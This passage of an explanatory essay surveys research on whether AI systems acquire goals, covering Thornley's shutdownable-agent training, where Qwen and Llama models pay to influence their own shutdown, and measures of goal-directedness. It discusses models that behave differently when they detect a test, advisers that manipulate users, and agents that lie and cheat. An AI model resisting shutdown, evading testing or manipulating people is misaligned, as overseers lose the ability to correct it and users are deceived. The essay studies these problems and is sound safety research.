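The board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. In principle, somebody could exploit this cycle to take money from it repeatedly. Companies face fierce competition and still use majority voting, so either the danger is small or voting has benefits that outweigh it. The comparison is suggestive, but developers optimise a model more thoroughly than anyone optimises a board, because they can put the model through millions of graded attempts.

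Bales then weighs the benefits of becoming immune to money pumps against the drawbacks. A money pump only works if somebody knows about an agent's circular preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Even a perfectly consistent agent can lose money to a fraudster who lies about what is for sale. If developers can only put in limited effort, they might protect a system better by teaching it about fraud or the stock market. No computer can be exactly consistent when the world has enough possible states, so real systems can only approximate consistency.

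Becoming consistent has a further drawback for systems that improve themselves or design their successors. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and considers building a successor with consistent preferences. The successor must drop one of the three, so it might prefer A to C and pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse. An inconsistent system therefore doesn't always have a reason to want consistency, which weakens the claim that such systems will correct themselves.

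Greater intelligence might even make agents less consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to obeying the axioms, perhaps because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep in order. He regards this as far from decisive. Overall, he expects the risk of exploitation to push advanced systems towards maximising expected utility, though not all the way, and mainly in situations that they often meet and where that risk is serious.

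### Agents with gaps on purpose

If incomplete preferences are compatible with competence, it should be possible to build a competent agent that has them. Thornley wants to do so because an agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, while one that prefers to stop has a reason to get itself switched off. An agent that was indifferent would come to prefer running longer if doing so offered any small advantage, whereas an agent with a preferential gap can still lack a preference.

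*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a productive hour to an idle one but have no preference between an hour and a day. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will never give anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely. That would be like deciding to settle a question with a coin toss and then paying someone to bias the coin.

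Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on very simple agents, which moved around a small grid collecting coins. A run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button. In a short run the best plan was to collect a coin worth 2, and in a long run to collect one worth 3. The agent played a series of 64 runs without being able to tell which one it was in, and for each coin it received

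λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

- c is the value of the coin.
- m is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose.
- N is the number of earlier runs of that length in the series.
- i is the position of the current run in the series.
- k is the number of lengths available, here two.
- λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.9.

Suppose the agent's first two runs were both long. In the third, the reward is multiplied by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 if the run is long and by 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11 if it is short. This favours whichever length has been rarer. Since the agent can't keep count, it can't alternate, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect the best coins available.

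Thornley and colleagues measured "neutrality" by how random the agent's choice of length was, from 0 for always making the same choice to 1 for an even split. "Usefulness" was the share of the available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. They compared their agents with others whose reward was simply the value of each coin they collected.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | Reward that favours the rarer length |
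|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97 per cent of the time. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. With the new reward, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, which corresponds to choosing the less common length at least 11 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised the value of its coins would always have taken the more valuable one.

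These agents are a counterexample to the claim that optimisation must produce a utility maximiser. Training pushed them to maximise expected reward, and Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that does so is perfectly neutral. On their account, such an agent has incomplete preferences, so no utility function over courses of events represents it. One could still write down a utility function like Shah's, which rewards whatever the agent does, but it would be as uninformative as the one for the twitching robot.

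Larger systems gave more mixed results. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used the same type of reward on neural networks and tested them in grids they had not seen. According to the abstract of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, their usefulness was 11 or 18 per cent higher than that of conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. The study also covered two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave them an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. As Cullen and colleagues report, training changed their behaviour as follows:

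| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

In theory a neutral agent never pays, so probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 are still well above the target of zero. But on almost every prompt, paying was no longer the models' most likely choice, even though their training had not included this kind of situation.

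Gaps also have a drawback. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a neutral agent ignores how much more it could achieve in a longer run. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100, while a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because that measure compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Even in the original grid, a neutral agent that plays perfectly averages 2.5, while an ordinary one gets 3. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem.

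So a competent agent can have gaps, but buyers who want the most coins will prefer an agent without them. The case for expecting utility maximisers therefore rests on commercial incentives, which support it fairly strongly, and not on mathematics.

Gaps in an agent's preferences may be desirable for reasons other than shutdown. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's choices, and can then act at once, do nothing or defer to the person. Developers often train language models on similar data, collected by requiring people to pick one of two answers. But someone who values both accuracy and tact may be unable to compare an accurate, rude answer with a vague, polite one, and if forced to choose, may pick the first one day and the second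 the next.

To the robot, this looks like a person making mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about what the person wants will then always avoid the person's supervision. In their model, the problem goes away if the person can answer that the options are incomparable and is otherwise rational. They also want an instruction to shut down to outrank every other consideration, however large, which requires giving up continuity as well.

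Their results weaken the prediction that capable systems will come to maximise utility, because developers who accepted their advice would build systems that violate two of the four axioms. The results don't refute the prediction, because they concern what designers *should* build.

### What competence does require

*General Agents Need World Models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its policy must contain a predictive model of its environment. Someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can extract that model.

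Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. Before it makes ten pulls, a tester asks it to commit to one of two results: the door opens more than r times, or it opens at most r times. A competent robot will choose "more than r" for every r up to 6 and "at most r" from 7 upwards. The tester can infer from the switch that the robot expects the door to open about seven times in ten, even if no engineer can find that number inside it. The more steps the robot can handle and the fewer mistakes it makes, the more accurate its model of its environment must be. A robot that is only good at single-step goals needn't have such a model.

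This does not give the robot a utility function, because the tester supplies all the goals. The robot has to be as good at keeping the door shut as at getting it open, so we can't tell from its choices across the whole test which it would prefer if left alone. Only its estimate of what the lever will do stays the same from one goal to the next. Calculating expected utility takes both probabilities and utilities, but the theorem concerns only the probabilities.

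The result therefore fits well with the idea of a general intelligence that takes its goals as input. It also gives some support to reasoning-based definitions, since it implies that a broadly competent system must also have knowledge. The theorem doesn't imply the converse, because a predictor could have an excellent model of the lever and never try to open the door.

### The conclusion that survives

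A weaker form of the coherence argument is still plausible. A system will probably come closer to maximising expected utility if the following conditions hold:

- The system already has preferences between outcomes, or its developers select versions of it by the outcomes they produce.
- It often meets situations in which inconsistent choices waste something that it or its developers value.
- The system, its developers or its competitors can find and remove the inconsistency for less than it costs to leave it alone.

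The first condition matters most for a system without goals, because capability alone doesn't satisfy it. Where all three conditions hold, the resulting utility function will be approximate. It may also have gaps, because an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid losses from them. The function will mainly cover outcomes that somebody graded.

| System | Preferences that could be inconsistent | Selection by later outcomes | Pressure towards maximising utility |
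|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | Slight, when engineers choose a design | Almost none |
| Classical chess engine | Its scores for positions | Yes, when programmers keep the versions that win | Strong, but only within the game |
| Twitching robot | None | None | None |
| Pretrained language model | Unclear | None, since it learns to predict fixed text | Weak |
| Scientist AI predictor | None, if it works as intended | None intended | None, unless people start selecting it by the effects of its answers |
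| Tool-using language model | Probably some | Yes, through rewards for finished tasks | Strongest of the six |

Even for the tool-using model, the pressure to act consistently is uneven. Developers who reward it for repairing programs will quickly remove any habit of undoing its own repairs, because that habit lowers its score. But if nobody grades its holiday recommendations, the same model might recommend the cheaper of two holidays in the morning and the more expensive one in the afternoon, and keep doing so in every later version.

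## Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

Most tests for goals are based on a system's behaviour, because nobody can yet identify a goal from the internal workings of a large neural network. These tests usually build on Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. On this view, a system has goals to the extent that assuming them helps an observer predict its behaviour. The *physical stance* instead predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

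*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. One could describe a stone as wanting to reach the ground, but this wouldn't explain why it falls along a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

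Under this approach, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some researchers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say these only behave as if they were agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent. The formal tests avoid this problem by restricting which goals an observer may propose.

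*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) counts a system as a rational agent only if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the world and its actions as the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs. A system that only updates its beliefs correctly meets just the first condition, so it does not count as an agent.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A *device* is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is one described by a goal it tries to reach. An observer who starts out undecided watches the behaviour and applies Bayes' rule:

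P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanation, the triangle has one of four goals, one for each balloon, and takes the best route apart from some random mistakes. The device explanation is a table that gives a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations and about 280 trillion possible tables, so the observer has to learn the entries by watching. For a combination it hasn't seen before, the observer gives each of the four moves a probability of 25 per cent. After seeing one move, it gives that move 40 per cent the next time the same combination occurs.

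The table shows how surprising the whole path is under each explanation, on the same logarithmic scale as for the active predictor. A lower value means the explanation fits the path better.

| Behaviour | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
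| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92 per cent probability |

The straight path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation, which made the observer 99.9 per cent sure that the path came from an agent. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counts as an agent, because a system without a goal would be unlikely to reach such an awkward spot.

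The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. When the observer assumed a single fixed goal, the agent explanation had a surprise of 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation's 64.5. When the observer allowed for an occasional change of goal, the agent explanation's surprise fell to 30.3, well below the device explanation's. A triangle pursuing something other than a balloon might look like a device. But allowing every possible goal would be useless, because that would include functions like Shah's that reward whatever the system does.

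### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. They propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

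Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. Setting off to the right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and setting off to the left gets it with a probability of 0.3. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse was going right for the sake of the cheese, it will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that goes right out of habit will do so in all three cases.

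Information about the change must be able to reach the system, so whether it counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. An existing thermostat will not adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat *together with its design process*, because the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the replacement. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

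That last conclusion seems too strict for systems that can plan or pick up new information after training. If a programmer changed the rules of chess inside a classical engine, the same search would find different moves. A tool-using language model may read in a manual that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stop using the command without retraining.

The criterion can detect influence that a designer meant to rule out. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how the user model is built. If developers build it from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, a change in how content affects people's opinions will change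 the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. The system's influence on opinions then counts as goal-directed under the criterion.

Their method also depends on what the investigator chooses to include. If the investigator leaves the cheese out of the description of the mouse's world, the mouse's position will look like its goal. And the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, although some systems seem much more goal-directed than others.

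### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a matter of degree instead. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying to achieve a certain goal than by guessing at random. This requires a prediction of what an agent with that goal would do, and such an agent might be good or bad at getting what it wants. So for every level of success that is possible, they take the *most random* policy that achieves exactly that level. Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. "Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

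MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(d | s) − log(1/n))].

- π is the system's actual policy, which determines how often each situation and choice occurs in the average E.
- d is a choice, s is what the system observes when it makes that choice, and n is the number of options.
- π′ is one of the most-random policies for the goal in question.
- The sum runs over all the system's choices.

When there is a single choice, the most-random policies give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents the agent's competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best option.

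Consider a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal chances, and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. Let the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction sets β at about 1.1, which also gives the cheese 90 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.

A uniform guess always scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

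| How often the mouse takes the cheese | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.69 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 0.37 |

In the last row, a mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. By the same logic, a thermostat mistakenly wired to a cooler would score as high as one that works. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making such scores negative but leave out the sign for simplicity.

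The score measures how goal-directed a system is towards a particular outcome. A mouse that runs to the right every time finds the cheese in half the trials, so it scores 0 for cheese, but it scores the full 0.69 for ending up on the right. If the investigator doesn't know what goal the system might have, a computer can search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is always 0 for an outcome the system can't affect, so a weather forecaster, for example, isn't goal-directed towards the weather.

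They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and earns 10 points in a goal square at the top right, but loses 10 on any of the cliff squares in between and 1 everywhere else. A wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30 per cent of the time. In one experiment, they varied the agent's probability of making a random move from 0.1 to 0.9.

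| Share of random moves | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the agent becomes more random. The low figures in the middle column are probably due to the model of mistakes, in which serious errors are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to stray off the cliff as anywhere else.

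In the other experiment, the agent always played perfectly and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the actual reward dropped from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easier goal provides less evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those squares were rewarded.

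MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of MEG. Calculating it requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings alone are not enough, and the calculation may be infeasible for large systems. If the outcome is the system's own output, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. The score may be misleadingly low if the outcome the system is actually pursuing isn't among those measured. A score from one set of circumstances may not hold in another.

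An honest predictor can also score as an agent on this measure. Suppose a forecaster announces rain whenever rain is coming, and people take umbrellas when it does. Its forecasts are exactly what someone would choose to keep people dry, so it gets the maximum score for that goal. Kenton's criterion can distinguish such a forecaster from one that wants people dry. If people began leaving their umbrellas at home whenever they heard a forecast of rain, the one that wanted them dry would start to lie, while the honest one would go on announcing rain. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under such changes may help to distinguish real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to later work.

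Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that takes less computation. They asked how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a *sparse* reward, one that only a few situations provide, than from a less goal-directed way of generating policies. A sparse reward forces a system to plan ahead. In small artificial worlds, the best clue to a policy's origin was whether it tended to stay in the same place. They then fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, using a training signal from one token (a fragment of text), ten tokens or all tokens in each passage. A classifier could distinguish the versions by their internal activity, even on a different set of maths problems. This may show only that training leaves traces, since learning from one token in a passage is very different from pursuing a distant goal.

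### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't apply itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose co-authors include Shah, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − score of random actions) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − score of random actions).

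Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high, a model using all its abilities would build one 17 centimetres high, and the model actually builds one 16 centimetres high. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it to measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes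 with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10 centimetres. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

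The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of the models. The score also differs from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at stacking blocks to order, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not come close to its full ability.

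The test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and a model that takes few measurements could be pursuing that goal very well. The method also assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model held back on the small tasks too, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The scores are weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable than the ones tested.

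*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also recognises that failure may come from a lack of ability, so it tests ability first. It then changes the environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with goals that required intermediate steps. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected its behaviour, so a tester who saw only that behaviour could easily attribute the wrong goal to it. The study therefore also uses probes, simple programs that try to read information about the goal from the network's internal activity, before and after the agent reasons.

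### Whether stated preferences fit a utility function

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of preferring x to y is

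P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for a system that tossed a coin for each pair. Their preferences over gambles also came closer to expected utility, and they tended to value a situation more when it was likely to lead to a good outcome. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

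"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) also reports some disturbing values. It estimates that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Both answers are only text, so it is hard to know which to believe.

Consistency is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. A program that always picked the longer of two sentences would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The results on gambles and on likely consequences make such a simple rule a less plausible explanation for large models, but the preferences a model gives by default may still belong to the character of a helpful assistant. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and computed a separate set of utilities for each. One network can therefore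 produce many sets of preferences, depending on whom it is portraying. The assistant character's values still matter because users interact with that character, but they don't show that the network pursues anything when it plays a different part.

The format of the questions also affects the result. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't indicate that two outcomes are incomparable, so the method can't easily detect the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. If a model always chose "A", averaging over both orders of the options would make it look indifferent. Because choosing between descriptions is different from acting, a tester would learn more by giving the model a chance to bring about its top-ranked outcome, even if that meant doing worse at the task it was working on.

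### Consistent and inconsistent errors

We would expect a system that pursued the wrong goal to err in the same direction every time. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that very intelligent systems would be so consistent, since humans are often "a hot mess" of irrational behaviour and changing objectives. In a small survey, he asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. But these rankings depend on what people mean by coherence. A commenter on *the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* pointed out that the essay placed a thermostat among the most coherent systems, which suggests that it was measuring simplicity.

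Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. They had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10:

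| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that required longer reasoning. Such questions are harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were markedly more incoherent.

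Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, but a system that acts in the world often cannot try several actions and average them.

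*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of the error that comes from variance. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would score close to 1 although it almost never went wrong, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main comparison, between questions with more and less reasoning, doesn't settle the conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. Still, a model that wanders off during a hard problem may reason at length because it is confused, so the length need not cause the incoherence.

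The greater difficulty in looking for goals this way is that bias is measured against a target the tester chose. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for their tasks were close to what people intended, and they expect bias to dominate where an objective is badly wrong. Their results therefore show how models fail at tasks they were more or less trained to do. The results are much weaker evidence of whether a model has some other goal, which might not affect its answers to science questions at all.

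### Goals that a test does not bring out

All these tests can miss a goal that makes no difference in the circumstances tested. Carlsmith's two models, one that wants coins and one that wants anything gold, would get identical MEG scores for coins in every room where coins were the only gold things. Both would also pass Kenton's test if the experimenter moved the coins. The difference appears only when somebody adds a gold cup, and the experimenter wouldn't think of adding one without some idea of what the model might want.

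A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. If it pursues its own goal only when it believes that nobody is checking, it will appear strongly directed towards the assigned task during testing. The first critique of the hot mess paper objects that the paper's design largely assumes away such models. More varied tests help only if the model cannot tell some of them from ordinary use. Evidence from inside the network could help more, because it need not depend on how the model chooses to behave, but a probe finds only the information it was trained to find.

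The verdicts in the table are provisional because nobody has run all these tests on all six systems. They are based mostly on what is known about how the systems work.

| System | Agent or device | If its actions had different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | It would carry on as before, though its designers would change it |
| Classical chess engine | Agent, within the game | It would find different moves, once a programmer had entered the new rules |
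| Twitching robot | Device | It would go on twitching |
| Pretrained language model | Unclear, since it can write as many different agents | Probably no change, unless the text it was continuing described someone who would adapt |
| Scientist AI predictor | Device, if it works as intended | Its answers should change only if the facts in question did |
| Tool-using language model | Agent, at least during a task | It would often adapt, if it noticed |

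The last column suggests a simple experiment for the Scientist AI predictor. Developers could ask it whether a certain bridge collapsed in 1990, and vary only what happens after it answers. In one version nothing happens, in another a "yes" gives the predictor more computing power, and in a third a "yes" gets it switched off. These consequences don't affect whether the bridge collapsed, so the predictor should give the same probability each time. A consistent shift towards the answer that brought more computing power would be good evidence that the predictor had acquired a goal.

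## Checking whether a system built without goals will stay that way

A test for goals applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the software around it at the time. Developers retrain models and customers connect them to new tools, so anyone who finds no goal in a system should also ask how it might acquire one. People were arguing about this before large language models existed.

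### Tools, agents and services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) of the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on AI risk, partly because it seemed to assume that a general AI would maximise a utility function. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. He granted that one could fit a utility function to what it does, as to any behaviour, but saw no reason why it would trick a driver.

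Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. He thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default, since nearly all existing software could run as one. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person.

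Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. The full explanation of why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. Designers would therefore want the program to look for explanations that people can understand, which would mean choosing its words by their predicted effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

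The example shows that it matters what the program scores. A route finder that ranks *routes* by driving time does not need to model the driver. One that ranks *displays* by how soon the driver will arrive might exaggerate the traffic on a scenic road that the driver likes. Both programs only put a picture on a screen, but the second chooses the picture for its effect on the driver. So leaving out the execution step is not enough to keep a system free of goals.

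Yudkowsky also doubted that people would settle for tools. Computers reallocate memory without anyone's approval, and trading programs buy and sell faster than a person could read a recommendation. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen developed this into a general argument that there is pressure to turn tools into agents. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will tend to beat one that doesn't. A system that chooses its own experiments, training examples and calculations will also learn faster than one that has to be given them, so even a developer who only wants better answers has a reason to let the system act.

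K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that people would build agents but denied that general intelligence had to be an agent. He expected a growing collection of AI services, such as translation and engineering design, including services that develop new services. In an EA Global talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" has the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". These services would produce agents, among other things, but progress would not depend on them.

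Drexler also argued that developers can optimise advice without optimising it to persuade. Suppose a medical adviser considers two treatments. One adds ten healthy years but only 30 per cent of patients would accept it, while the other adds six years and 90 per cent would accept it. If developers score the adviser on the years that patients actually gain, recommending the first treatment scores 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average and recommending the second scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The adviser could score higher still by frightening patients into accepting the first. If developers instead score it on the years gained by a patient who accepts, the first treatment scores ten and the second six, and frightening patients adds nothing. Drexler acknowledged that competition might still favour advisers whose messages appeal to people.

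Later systems supported parts of each view. Pretrained language models acquired very broad knowledge without anyone giving them a utility function, as Karnofsky's picture would suggest. But developers soon trained such models to act and sold them as agents, as one would expect from Yudkowsky and Gwern's arguments about incentives. Drexler had envisaged specialised systems for different services, but wrote in 2023 that a single language model could provide many of those services. He also thought general agents looked easier to build than he had expected.

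Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution still works in one sense, because a developer can disconnect a tool-using model from its tools and let it only propose commands. However, training has already shaped those proposals by rewarding the results of earlier ones, so the model may go on proposing whatever would have earned a reward. A user who follows the proposals then executes them in place of the tools.

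### Four routes by which goals enter

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) traces recent misbehaviour by AI agents to the way developers train them. Developers first train models to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at reasoning on problems with checkable answers, acting through tools or with people, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Bengio thinks that models acquire goals from both stages.

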